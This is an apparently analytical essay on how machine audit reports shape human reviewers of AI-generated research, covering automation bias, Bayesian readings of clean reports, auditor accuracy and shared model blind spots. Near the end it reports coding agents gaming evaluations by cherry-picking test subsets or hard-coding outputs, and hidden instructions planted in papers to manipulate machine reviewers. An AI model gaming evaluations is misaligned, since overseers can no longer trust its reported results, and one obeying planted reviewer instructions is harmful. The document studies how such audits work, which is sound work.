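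GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average, and developers who were given these reviews kept 89% of the comments. They therefore started with almost as many planted issues as unaided developers found, and added few more. The additional issues they got from GPT-4 were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and their ratings averaged 1.6 for these issues and 2.2 for the planted ones. One bug that GPT-4 missed was a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of base 16.

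Reviews that started from a machine-written one took longer on average, but neither that difference nor the differences in confidence were statistically significant.

These figures allow a rough estimate of *u*. If developers kept every correct flag, they raised the share of planted issues found from 42% to 50%. They therefore found 8 of every 58 issues that GPT-4 had missed, so *u* was about 0.14. If they kept only 89% of the correct flags, *u* was about 0.22. Neither estimate is precise, because both combine a mean (42%) with a median (50%).

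Measuring the bias requires knowing how often unaided developers found the issues that GPT-4 missed, which Tufano and colleagues do not report. But the formula limits the possible values. If the totals with and without the report are equal, any gain on the flagged issues must have been offset by an equal loss on the others. There was no bias only if unaided developers would have found the flagged issues about as often as aided developers kept them, which seems unlikely. If unaided developers would have found 70% of the flagged issues, they must have found about 36% of the issues that GPT-4 missed. Developers who had its review found 14% of those, so the bias would be 22 percentage points.

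The weak point is the assumption that the totals are equal, because the margin of error is wide with 24 reviews per condition. If unaided developers find half of the planted issues, the researchers' regression is consistent with developers who have GPT-4's review finding anywhere from about a third to two thirds. So the experiment can't rule out a useful gain or a substantial loss in total detection.

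It also doesn't show that aided developers stopped looking. Their final reviews contained 11.8 issues on average, about 7.1 of them from GPT-4, so they added nearly five of their own, but these were seldom the planted ones.

Each aided developer commented on about as many lines as each unaided one. The gap between 371 and 484 lines appears only when all the reviews are combined, because aided developers tended to comment on the same lines as one another. On one Java program, three aided developers raised three issues in places where no one else in their group had commented, while three unaided developers raised eight.

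That matters for peer review, where several people read the same paper partly to catch what the others overlook. If three reviewers search independently and each has a 30% chance of finding a defect, there is about a 66% chance that at least one finds it. If the same audit report leads them all to the same places, the chance could be little better than 30%. Tufano and colleagues recommend giving reviewers the machine's findings only after they have finished their own inspection.

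No one appears to have published a repeat of this experiment with a newer model. The programs were also much shorter than is typical in AI-generated research. A careful developer can read 500 lines in the time these participants took, but nobody reads thousands of lines of code and a long log that carefully, so both *u* and *m* would probably be lower in a real audit.

### Why the search falls short

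Radiologists have long known that a person who finds one abnormality on a film is more likely to miss a second. They call this *satisfaction of search*, on the theory that the first finding satisfies the person, who then stops looking early. An audit report can give a reviewer that first finding before they have started looking.

In the audit of the catalyst paper, the leading flag is that the formation energies are randomly generated. A reviewer who confirms this naturally stops reading, because it is reason enough to reject the paper. But if the authors replace the faulty lines and resubmit, the reviewer is likely to check the repair and miss defects elsewhere in the code, which no human has read yet.

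Reviewers can also look at a defect and dismiss it. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* separates the search for a suspicious mass from the decision about what it is. The software's marks may affect the search by drawing attention away from other areas. In one of the paper's experiments, the decision also suffered when the mark was wrong, as participants were more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign mass. This effect did not appear in all of the same laboratory's other experiments. Alberdi and colleagues suspect that some readers saw an abnormality but dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

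A reviewer reading an audit report could reason the same way. They might notice something odd about how the program splits its data, remember that the auditor went through every file, and conclude that the split must be fine. In a survey for *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a study of a review tool in industry, one respondent worried that colleagues would assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it".

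The best remedy depends on which of these explanations is right. If reviewers stop searching too early, a rule that they must open certain files could fix the problem. The rule would do little for a reviewer who opens the file, sees the defect and dismisses it because the report did not flag it.

Reviewers may instead miss unflagged problems because checking the flags uses up their time. GPT-4's reviews contained about nine issues each, many of them trivial, and developers had to understand every one before deciding whether to keep it. If this is the main cause, shorter reports would raise *u* even if reviewers trusted the auditor just as much.

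### When a machine label makes people look longer

A recent experiment seems at first to contradict all this. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some segments as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each segment had the label for some participants but not others.

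Participants spent more time looking at a segment when it had the label. For the most complex segment, 25 lines long, the increase was about 15 seconds, or 60%. For very short segments, the difference was small. So a sign that a machine was involved does not always make people less attentive.

But the label identifies the author of the code, which invites suspicion of the labelled lines, especially from people who have seen language models make mistakes. An audit report comes from a checker, so it is natural to infer that a file it doesn't mention has passed. The label also draws attention to the lines it marks, as a flag does. Omission errors depend on the attention people give to everything else, and the analysis covered only the labelled segments.

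Reviewers who look at code for longer may not find more faults, either. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the code but deliberately did not measure whether participants detected them. They took the distance the eye jumped between points as a sign of how thoroughly someone was reading. This distance was the same with and without the label, though many participants said they reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. Fourteen of the 32 participants also used the prompt displayed in the label, so some of the extra time may have gone into comparing the code with the prompt.

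A scientist reviewing AI-generated research knows that a machine wrote the code and that a machine checked it. The first fact may lead the scientist to check the code more closely and the second less closely, but apparently no experiment has tested them together.

### Better auditors, and reviewers who would not have looked

Current models can do far better than GPT-4's 42%. On Yang and colleagues' test, the best detection rate rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Claude Opus 5 in five months of 2026. The bugs in that test differ from the issues Tufano and colleagues planted, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, if an auditor flags 72% of defects and the reviewer upholds 90% of those flags, together they find about 65% of the defects, even if the reviewer reads nothing else. A reviewer who would have found half unaided does better with the report.

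The detection rate is likely to be lower in research audits, for two reasons. First, the test contains only bugs that somebody eventually found, and a model will probably do worse on those that nobody has noticed. Second, performance fell by up to 25.5% on a company's private code, which the models could not have seen in training and where understanding a bug more often required knowledge of the project. The models won't have seen the code from a new AI-generated study either.

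The unaided rate, the other half of the comparison, may also be lower than 0.5. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists assessed machine-written reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. One machine review reported a coding error that, if real, made the paper's core data wrong. The expert commented that a human reviewer "would not open up the raw code" to find such an error. Another expert thought a machine's criticism was probably correct but couldn't be sure because they had not read all the code.

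If scientists rarely open the code, *h* for coding errors is close to zero, and a report that finds any of them helps. A net loss is most likely for problems that scientists normally look for themselves, such as an unsuitable statistical test or a conclusion that goes beyond the results.

A fall in *u* can also be sensible. If an auditor finds 95% of the defects of some kind, searching the unflagged part for the other 5% may be a poor use of the reviewer's time. Alberdi and colleagues similarly argue that relying on the absence of marks in cancer screening could be rational in some circumstances. So a gap between *m* and *u* is a misjudgement only if the auditor's record did not justify the reduced effort. A detection rate of 42% clearly did not justify it, since the auditor missed more than half of the defects.

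### Whether the reviewer adds anything to the auditor

As auditors improve, it becomes more reasonable to ask whether the reviewer is helping. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

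The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. When classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. They suggest this is because people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

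Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI and found a similar pattern. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. The larger of these analyses covers 1,955 results, but only 171 of them included a measurement of AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the human checks were small, so the exact values are somewhat uncertain.

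Under the formula, a reviewer improves on the auditor's detection rate only if the defects they find themselves, (1 − *s*)*u*, outnumber the true flags they dismiss, *s*(1 − *a*). If the reviewer upholds 90% of true flags, a *u* of about 0.07 is enough to improve on an auditor with a detection rate of 0.4, because so many defects remain to be found. At a detection rate of 0.72, the reviewer needs a *u* of about 0.26, and the remaining defects are probably harder to find. A reviewer with the *u* of 0.14 estimated from Tufano and colleagues' experiment would raise the detection rate with the weaker auditor but lower it with the stronger one.

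This counts only the real defects found. A reviewer who rejects false flags may still be valuable, because an auditor working alone would wrongly report defects in sound research.

The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is a correlation across very different experiments, and only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis had fixed such a division in advance. Dividing the work is still a reasonable idea for audits, because an auditor is badly placed to find some problems.

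### What code and logs often cannot show

An auditor can examine only what is in the files, and someone may have run experiments outside the logged environment or before logging began. If a researcher tried twelve versions of a method elsewhere and then gave the AI system the one that worked, the log will show a single successful experiment. An auditor might notice a gap in the run numbers, but often the files will contain no sign of the earlier attempts.

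| Problem | Why the files may not reveal it | What the reviewer can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Unlogged runs | The log covers only part of the work | How many versions did anyone try, and where? |
| A missing control | No line of code is wrong | What else could explain the result, and which run rules it out? |
| A wrong question | The program measures the wrong thing correctly | Would this measurement change if the claim were false? |
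| Faulty source data | The program treats bad labels like good ones | Where did the labels come from, and who checked a sample? |

A missing control is hard to flag for an auditor that looks for evidence to cite, because an experiment that nobody ran has no file or line number. Suppose an AI system adds a component to a model, trains the new version for longer than the original, and reports better accuracy. The component may have done nothing, and finding out would require training the original for the same length of time. A language model can suggest this control if asked about the study's design, but an instruction to check the code against the paper doesn't cover the design.

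A thorough audit may even mislead reviewers when a study asks the wrong question. For example, a study could use exam questions to argue that a model is safe for treating patients. If every number were correct and every run reproducible, the audit report would rightly flag no problem with the code, but the paper's main claim would still lack support.

Auditors can also rely too readily on the research's description of itself. Yang and colleagues found cases in which models missed a bug because they relied on misleading code comments or descriptions of a change. In AI-generated research, the AI system may have written the comments as well as the code. If it misunderstood the method, the comments will agree with the code because both contain the same mistake.

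AI reviewers seem to concentrate on the code itself. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, found that over 95% of the comments by AI agents concerned code improvements or defects. Human reviewers also raised matters such as testing and whether they understood the change.

A single detection rate can hide this unevenness. Suppose half of a study's defects are in the code and half in its design, and the auditor flags 80% of the coding defects and none of the design defects. Its overall rate is 40%, as in the example at the start, but for the design defects *D* equals *u*. If the reviewer would have found half of the design defects unaided but finds only 30% after reading the report, there are no true flags to make up for the loss. A reviewer with only a few hours would do better to start with the design, where many of the questions can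 be answered without opening the code.

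## Confidence after a report that finds nothing

A clean report gives the reviewer no findings to check, and it can read the same whether the research is sound or the auditor missed a defect. How much confidence it justifies depends on how often the auditor gives clean reports to sound research and to defective research, and on how likely a defect was before the audit.

### What a clean report warrants

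The simplest version of the question is whether a project contains at least one serious defect. Write *p* for the probability of that before the audit, *S* for the chance that the auditor flags a defective project, and *C* for the chance that a sound project gets a clean report. (The capital *S* is about whole projects, whereas the detection rate *s* is about single defects.) Bayes' rule then gives

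P(defect | clean) = *p*(1 − *S*) / [*p*(1 − *S*) + (1 − *p*)*C*]

Suppose *S* is 0.7, *C* is 0.8, and 50 of 100 projects are defective. The auditor gives a clean report to 15 of the defective projects and 40 of the sound ones, so a clean report lowers the probability of a defect from 50% to about 27%. If 80 of the 100 are defective, 24 defective projects and 16 sound ones get a clean report. The probability falls only from 80% to 60%, so a reviewer who accepts every project with a clean report will accept more defective projects than sound ones.

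A clean report multiplies the odds of a defect by (1 − *S*)/*C*, which is 0.375 here, whatever the value of *p*. A multiplier of 1 would mean the report carries no information. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the auditor's multiplier was 0.95 when it had only the paper, because it flagged faulty and sound projects almost equally often. With the logs and code, its multiplier was 0.31.

The reviewer has to estimate *p* from evidence outside the audit report, such as how earlier projects by the same AI system turned out. Two reviewers who start with different estimates of *p* should still disagree after reading the same clean report.

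### When a project may have several defects

Whether the number of flags helps a reviewer estimate how many defects remain depends on what the reviewer knows about the average number of defects per project. Real projects have no fixed total, so the reviewer can't subtract the defects found from it, as they could if every project had exactly five.

Suppose the number of defects follows a Poisson distribution with a known mean, as it does when defects arise independently at a steady rate, and the auditor detects each defect independently with probability *s*. Then the number of defects it flags is independent of the number it misses. With a mean of 4 and *s* = 0.6, the reviewer should expect 1.6 missed defects, with an 80% chance of at least one, whether the auditor flags none or ten.

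In practice nobody knows the mean, because some projects are careful and others careless. A gamma distribution with shape 2 and rate 0.5 describes this uncertainty, with an average of 4 defects per project. After *k* flags, the expected number of unflagged defects is (1 − *s*)(2 + *k*)/(0.5 + *s*), and the chance that there are none is [(0.5 + *s*)/1.5] to the power 2 + *k*. At *s* = 0.6, this gives:

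| Flags in the report | Expected unflagged defects | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 46% |
| 1 | 1.09 | 61% |
| 2 | 1.45 | 71% |
| 5 | 2.55 | 89% |

A clean report is good news here because it suggests a careful project, but the chance that a defect remains is still close to even. Five flags suggest a careless project, which gives the reviewer reason to search the unflagged part harder. Satisfaction of search, the tendency to look less carefully after finding something, would lead the reviewer to search that part less.

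The table assumes that the auditor raises no false flags. This matters little for a clean report, which has no flags, but it exaggerates the figures in the other rows. If two of five flags are false, the reviewer should count only three. The table also assumes that the auditor detects each defect independently. This is a more serious problem, because auditors tend to miss some kinds of defect every time.

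### How accurate current auditors are

Dong (2026) measured CrossAudit, which requires the auditor to come from a different vendor than the author, in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra audited it. Dong also planted faults in half of a set of data tables. An item counted as flagged if any of several readings found a problem serious enough to block the work. The last column applies the formula above, assuming half of the items are defective.

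| Material | Defective items flagged | Sound items flagged | Chance of a defect after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| General code, eight readings | 30.0% | 16.0% | 45% |
| Scientific code, one reading | 61.7% | 19.8% | 32% |
| Scientific code, eight readings | 72.8% | 36.0% | 30% |
| Data tables, four readings | 46.4% | 2.9% | 36% |
| Data tables, four readings plus a validator | 80.0% | 2.9% | 17% |

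The scientific code consists of single steps from research problems in 16 fields, with numeric tests that scientists wrote. The general code is harder to audit, because the faulty functions had passed one set of tests and failed only a stricter, hidden set.

Reading the scientific code eight times instead of once raised detection from 62% to 73%, but it also nearly doubled the flags on sound code, so a clean report meant almost the same as before. Instructions that presented the whole research problem as the task, and not just the step under audit, had a similar effect. With them, the auditor flagged 87.7% of faulty code and 68.7% of sound code. The chance of a defect after a clean report was then 28%, hardly better than 30%, and fewer than a third of sound programs received a clean report. Someone who compared auditors by detection rate alone would prefer those instructions but gain very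 little from them.

The validator for the data tables is an ordinary program that Dong wrote from the tables' documentation. It helps because the language model missed every case of some kinds of fault. The model flagged none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows and none of the 20 in which someone had shuffled the column of values to predict. However well the model did on average, its clean reports were no evidence that a table was free of those two faults.

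Ordinary programs also miss errors. In another part of the study, a program checked that every number in a research report matched its source. It flagged all 49 reports that did not match their own files, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong value appeared in the log, the results file and the report. The language model flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the right value from the code. A passed check in an audit report that "all numbers trace to their source" therefore does not rule out an error that was copied into every file.

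Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested newer models on code review. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, they asked three Claude 5.5 models to accept or reject 90 patches to Django, a widely used web framework. Other AI agents had written the patches, and all 90 had passed the standard tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter criteria. At medium effort, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones.

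If half of all patches are wrong, a patch that Opus accepts has a 33% chance of being wrong. The stricter tests reject about one in six of the Django patches that pass the standard ones. At that rate, Opus's acceptance lowers the chance that a patch is wrong from about 17% to 9%. The true figures may be better, because in 32 of the 55 cases the original request may not have required what the strict test checked, so some of the apparent misses could be correct decisions.

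A clean verdict can also follow almost no examination. In 18 of its 90 reviews at low effort, Opus produced no reasoning before its verdict, and it accepted the patch every time. Of those 18 patches, 12 were correct, compared with 21 of the 52 it accepted after some reasoning. The model apparently skipped reasoning on easy cases, so a short review is not in itself a sign of a bad one.

### Which accuracy figure to use

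The formula requires a rate for whole projects, a rate for sound projects, and data on defects like those in the research under review. Few published figures meet all three conditions.

Yang and colleagues measured a detection rate of about 72% on real bugs, but every task in their test contained a bug. The rate is therefore an estimate of *s*, and the test cannot be used to estimate *C*. A project with several defects is more likely to receive at least one flag than a project with one, so *S* can be well above *s*.

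Planted errors tend to give higher figures. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) tested an auditor that examines the full record of an AI research system's work, and it achieved an F1 score of 96.5% on errors the researchers had inserted. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct, and a score that high means both were at least 93%. *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (2026) tested four models on programs that evaluate trading strategies on past data, and three of them detected every rigged program. These results suggest that an auditor can be very good at recognising faults that leave a clear trace. But an auditor with a perfect score on a few dozen cases could still miss several per cent of such faults in a larger sample.

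*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of instruction files, which tell AI coding agents how to work on a project. Two of the tools, OpenCode and Claude, detected only 3.9% and 3.2% of the problems that people had caught. Some reviews did worse than miss the problem, including one in which the model described the flaw as a strength.

Estimates of *C* also vary. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 preprints and found false-positive rates below 10% on the clean copies for most of twelve systems. In the backtest study, the models with perfect detection differed by 79 percentage points in how often they flagged sound programs. One change to the prompt cut DeepSeek's false-flag rate from 20.8% to zero without reducing detection.

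Items labeled "sound" sometimes contain mistakes too. In Dong's study of research results, the auditor flagged 12 of 74 supposedly clean items. Dong read all 12 flags and found that 8 correctly identified mistakes he had made in building the items.

Dong's figures for scientific code are probably the nearest match for AI-generated research, with *S* at roughly 0.6 to 0.75 and *C* at 0.65 to 0.8. These rough values come from one benchmark, in which the programs are small, a single model wrote the code, and some tests may be wrong. A reviewer who knows how the same auditor performed on similar projects should use that record instead.

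### Blind spots that the author and auditor share

An auditor may be reliable on some projects and miss most defects on others, which an average doesn't show. Suppose *s* is 0.9 for half of all projects and 0.3 for the rest, so that the average is still 0.6. With the same gamma distribution as before, the expected number of defects remaining after a clean report rises from 0.73 to 1.35, and the chance of at least one is 57%. This is because about three in four clean reports come from the projects that the auditor is bad at checking.

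This is a particular worry when a language model also wrote the research. The author and the auditor may have been trained on much of the same text, so the auditor may miss the author's mistakes.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured how much two models overlap in the errors they find. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), then planted five errors in each. A fresh session of the same model found 56 of the 150 errors, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 and missed 65. If their detections had been independent, both would have missed about 54.

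GPT-5.4 found 62.5% of the errors that Claude had found, but only 31% of those that Claude had missed. A clean report from a second auditor therefore deserves less weight than it would without the first audit. A clean report from a repeat review by the same model deserves even less, since a second Claude review found only 8 of the 94 remaining errors, raising the total from 56 to 64.

It isn't clear that using a different vendor helped, because GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. On the pieces where Song could compare them, one review by each model found 82 of 145 errors and two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76, which is not a significant difference. Song used an automatic matcher to identify which errors had been found and did not check its accuracy by hand. The errors were also deliberate, so the experiment doesn't test the most worrying case, in which the auditor shares the false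 belief that caused the author's error.

Dong's study used mistakes the author model made naturally. When Claude Haiku 4.5 audited its own scientific code, it flagged only about 26% of the faulty items and 18% of the sound ones. If the chance of a defect was 50% before the audit, a clean report from Haiku would lower it to 47%, while one from GPT-5.6 Terra would lower it to 30%. But Haiku is a small model, so its limited ability and the blind spots it shares with the code's author could both be responsible.

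Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger Anthropic model, raised a serious problem in only 3.6% of the faulty functions in the general code and 3.3% of the sound ones, so a clean report from it is almost no evidence that a function is sound. If every comment counts, however minor, it flagged 59.1% of the faulty functions and 34.0% of the sound ones. A report without any comments would therefore lower the chance of a fault from 50% to 38%. Reviewers should read any minor comments in a clean report before concluding that the auditor found nothing.

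Other mistakes depend on specialist rules that a model may not have learned. Zietsman (2026) gave four reviewing models five functions, each of which broke a rule from a professional field, and ran every review five times. None of the models ever detected that one function broke a rule for coding medical diagnoses. Another function swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. All five of Claude's reviews presented the swapped values as the official rule and described the code as correct, while Google's Gemini identified the error every time.

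Zietsman deliberately chose obscure rules, so the five functions can't show how common such failures are. They do illustrate why switching vendors only partly helps, since Gemini got the fuel rule right but no vendor's model got the diagnosis rule right. A scientist who knows the conventions of a field can check these points directly, even when the audit report includes a confident explanation of why they are correct.

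Auditors miss some faults because the study's description does not settle what the code should do, rather than because models lack knowledge. Comparing the code with such a description will not reveal the mistake. In Dong's study, three groups of auditors failed to flag 57 of the 110 faulty general functions. Two models later rated these 57 cases and judged that the written description left the correct behaviour open in 44 of them.

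### Radiologists shown a false "normal"

The clearest experiment on how people respond to a result that wrongly reports finding nothing again comes from medicine. In Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart. Half of the patients had lung cancer. For each image, the radiologists decided whether the patient needed a follow-up scan.

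In the first session, the radiologists worked alone. In the other three, they saw each image labeled "Normal" or "Abnormal" and believed that the labels came from an AI program. The researchers had chosen the labels themselves and marked four of the cancers "Normal". The researchers excluded one radiologist from the analysis for suspecting the experiment's purpose.

| Session | Share of the four cancers missed |
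|---|---|
| No AI label | 2.7% |
| Label kept in the patient's file | 33.0% |
| Label deleted afterwards | 26.7% |
| Label kept, with boxes around suspicious areas | 20.7% |

The same people read the same images with and without the label, so harder cancers can't explain the difference. In the terms used for unflagged defects, *m* was about 97% and *u* was between 67% and 79%, so the bias was 18 to 30 percentage points. But each figure comes from only 20 decisions, by five readers on four cancers. The 95% confidence interval for the 33.0% runs from 21.5% to 46.9%.

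The radiologists also missed fewer cancers in images labelled "Normal" when boxes were used, even though the boxes appeared only on images labelled "Abnormal". Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes reduced the effort needed for the "Abnormal" images and left more attention for the "Normal" ones. However, the session with boxes always came last, so practice could also have helped.

The radiologists had reason to give the labels some weight. Only 4 of the 41 "Normal" labels were wrong, so someone who saw only the label should have put the chance of cancer at about 10%, down from 50%. But the radiologists also had the image, and when they worked alone they almost always recommended a scan for these four patients. When they saw the label, they either trusted it over the better evidence in the image or did not look for that evidence because of it.

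People can also disagree with a machine that finds nothing. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reports 86 cases in which at least five of the study's radiologists contradicted the AI. The radiologists were right in 76 of them, and in 52 of those the AI had missed something. But the count covers only majority disagreements, so it leaves out any case in which most of the radiologists accepted a mistaken "no fracture".

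The radiologists in that study also agreed with one another more when they used the AI. Their agreement score for whole examinations rose from 0.52 to 0.74. Several peer reviewers who have read the same clean report could also reach the same verdict, and an editor might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

### Checking that makes people more confident in a wrong answer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) show in *Confirmation Bias* how a careful reviewer's investigation after reading a clean report can fail. They recruited 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 difficult two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and updated their estimate.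 Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a last estimate.

GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. When it was wrong, participants became more confident in its answer after reading it, and more confident again after doing their own research. Their confidence rose less than when GPT-4 was right, so the research helped them somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones, but not enough to turn them against the wrong ones. Their final accuracy was about 74%, close to what they would have scored by accepting every answer GPT-4 gave.

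The participants' explanations suggest a reason. One reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. Another looked for points where the research and the AI disagreed, found none, and took that as support for the AI's answer.

A search that finds nothing is a good reason for confidence only if it would probably have found the problem. Suppose the reviewer puts the chance of a defect at 27% after a clean report, then reads the unflagged part and finds nothing. If the reviewer would find a defect that the report missed half the time (*u* = 0.5), the chance falls to 16%. If *u* is 0.14, the rough estimate for developers who started from GPT-4's code reviews, the chance falls only to 24%, though an afternoon of reading can feel like far stronger evidence.

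GPT-4 also gave half of the participants questions meant to help them evaluate its answer, but these did not improve accuracy overall. Experts judged that only 39% of the questions accompanying wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. A reviewer who asks the auditor what to check after a clean report may have the same problem, because the auditor is poor at identifying what it has missed.

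The experiment has limits as evidence about scientists. The participants were mostly working outside their expertise, and GPT-4 is an old model. Every participant also saw GPT-4's answer before doing any research, so Recchia and colleagues could not measure how much confidence would have grown from research alone.

### Whether confidence or effort changes

Recchia's participants became more confident, but other experiments found little change. Bernstein's radiologists rated their confidence from 1 to 5 for every image. The AI labels changed their decisions but had minimal effects on these ratings. The developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment were not significantly more confident when they started from a machine's review, even though the review changed where they looked.

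A reviewer's confidence can be too high after a clean report even if it is no higher than usual. Suppose a reviewer normally reads all the code and ends up fairly confident in the result. After a clean report, the same reviewer reads only half the code and feels just as confident. That confidence is justified only if the report is good enough evidence to make up for the unread half, and a report from an auditor that misses half of all defects may not be.

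It is still unclear how often people read less after a clean report. The developers in Tufano's study did not save time, but their machine-written reviews always contained issues to evaluate. A clean report has none, so the reviewer could use the free time to search more widely or could finish early. A study of reports that all contain flags can't show which is more likely. Bernstein's results are consistent with people either searching less or being more willing to dismiss what they found.

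In Recchia's experiment, by contrast, everyone was asked to do the research, and confidence in wrong answers rose anyway. Requiring reviewers to spend a set amount of time on the code might therefore preserve their effort without improving their judgement. It could even make them more certain of a wrong verdict, since they can point to their own checking.

The closest test of scientists with an auditor had more encouraging results, but on a different question. Queen and colleagues inserted errors into AI-generated research and asked people to review it. Some participants had only the paper and code, while others could also question the auditor. The proportion of reported findings that matched an inserted error was nine times as large in the second group. But this auditor was very good at detecting inserted errors, so its users had few chances to be misled by one it missed. They could also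 question it, which readers of a finished report often can't do.

The experiments also measure confidence in different ways. Recchia's participants gave a probability that an answer was correct. Radiologists and developers rated how confident they felt in their own decision or review, which is not the same as estimating the chance that a defect remains. A developer can be sure that every comment in a review is right while knowing that the review is incomplete. After a clean report, the useful estimate is the probability that a serious defect remains. A reviewer who wants to improve on the formula's estimate needs new evidence, for example from a random sample of the unflagged part.

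## How people have checked machine audits of AI-generated research so far

In the medical and coding experiments, the researchers knew where the defects were, so they could count the mistakes people made when a machine helped them. People who check machine audits of real AI-generated research rarely have a list of known defects. What their checks can show depends heavily on whether they judged the research before or after seeing the machine's verdict.

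No one appears to have published a controlled study in which some scientists judge AI-generated research with a finished audit report and others judge the same research without one. Queen and colleagues' experiment comes closest. The remaining evidence comes from one conference, three research teams that checked their own machine auditors or reviewers, and a large set of findings that experts have yet to judge.

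### Experts who did not see the machine reviews

At Agents4Science, the conference for papers with an AI system as first author, human experts wrote their reviews without seeing the machine reviews. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) is the organisers' account. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored the 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6, using the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Human experts then used the same guidelines to review the 79 papers that averaged at least 4. The organisers considered both sets of reviews and accepted 48 papers.

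The experts worked blind, so their agreement with a model is independent evidence about that model. On the 79 papers, GPT-5's scores differed from the experts' by 0.91 points on average, Claude's by 1.09, and Gemini's by 2.73. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", but the expert who read it suspected that the authors had either left experiments unfinished or reported only the good results. If the expert had read Gemini's praise first and then written a milder review, nobody could have told whether the review was milder because of the paper or the praise.

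No expert read the 174 papers that fell below the threshold, so the comparison can't show how many good papers the models rejected. It also compares only overall scores, not the individual defects found. Two reviewers can give a paper the same score for different reasons, or find the same error and disagree about how much it matters. The organisers had also adjusted the models' instructions until the models' scores on past conference papers correlated well with human scores, which accounts for some of the agreement.

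The organisers also ran two automatic checks on the submissions. The first searched the web for every cited work and flagged at least one reference as possibly invented in about 56% of papers. The organisers describe no human check of these flags, so it is unclear how many were false. The second looked for hidden instructions meant to manipulate the machine reviewers. It found them in two papers, and the conference accepted neither.

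### Whether the code audits influenced the decisions

Agents4Science also published code audits, but it probably did not use them to choose papers. The conference's home page, *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025), gives 5 October 2025 as the decision date, but the audits of submission 284 and the catalyst paper are both dated 14 October. Bianchi and colleagues describe the reference check and the manipulation check but no code audit, and the conference's published answers to questions about the review process don't mention one either.

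The awards support the same conclusion. Agents4Science (2025) lists Submission 284, *BadScientist*, among the conference's three outstanding papers. Its audit had rated it HIGH risk, partly because of the mistaken flag about model names. The conference also gave a spotlight to a paper on finding catalysts with language models. This may be the submission that was rated CRITICAL risk for randomly generated results, but the only evidence for the match is the shared subject matter.

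The organisers may, however, have considered some audits when they made their decisions, perhaps earlier versions of the published ones. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, an author calls their accepted paper a borderline accept, "passing correctness checks and a code audit". But the author doesn't say when the audit took place, and may simply have seen a favourable audit result in Agents4Science's public table of submissions.

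The audits most likely came after the decisions, as extra information for readers, although two dates can't confirm this for every submission. If they did, the conference provides no evidence about how an audit report influences a reviewer.

It could still give an idea of what expert reviewers miss when they have no audit report. Nobody has a good figure for that in this kind of research. If the experts scored the papers before the audits existed, the audits could not have influenced their scores. Someone could then go through the public records, remove the false flags, and count how often experts recommended papers in which an audit later found a serious problem with the code.

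### Agreeing with an auditor's report

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, checked auditors more directly. They asked coding agents to improve published machine-learning models on scientific benchmarks. In a pilot with 12 tasks, the agents gamed the evaluation in five, for instance by reporting results on a favourable part of the test set or hard-coding the final outputs. The researchers then hid the test data from the agents and added an auditor that reads each run's logs and code and labels the run "clean" or "compromised".

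To test this arrangement, the researchers ran auditors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on the five pilot runs that had involved gaming. The auditors flagged the gaming in all 15 reports, which the researchers read and judged accurate. They also sampled 15 reports from the main experiments, where the auditor had cleared every run, and agreed with all of them.

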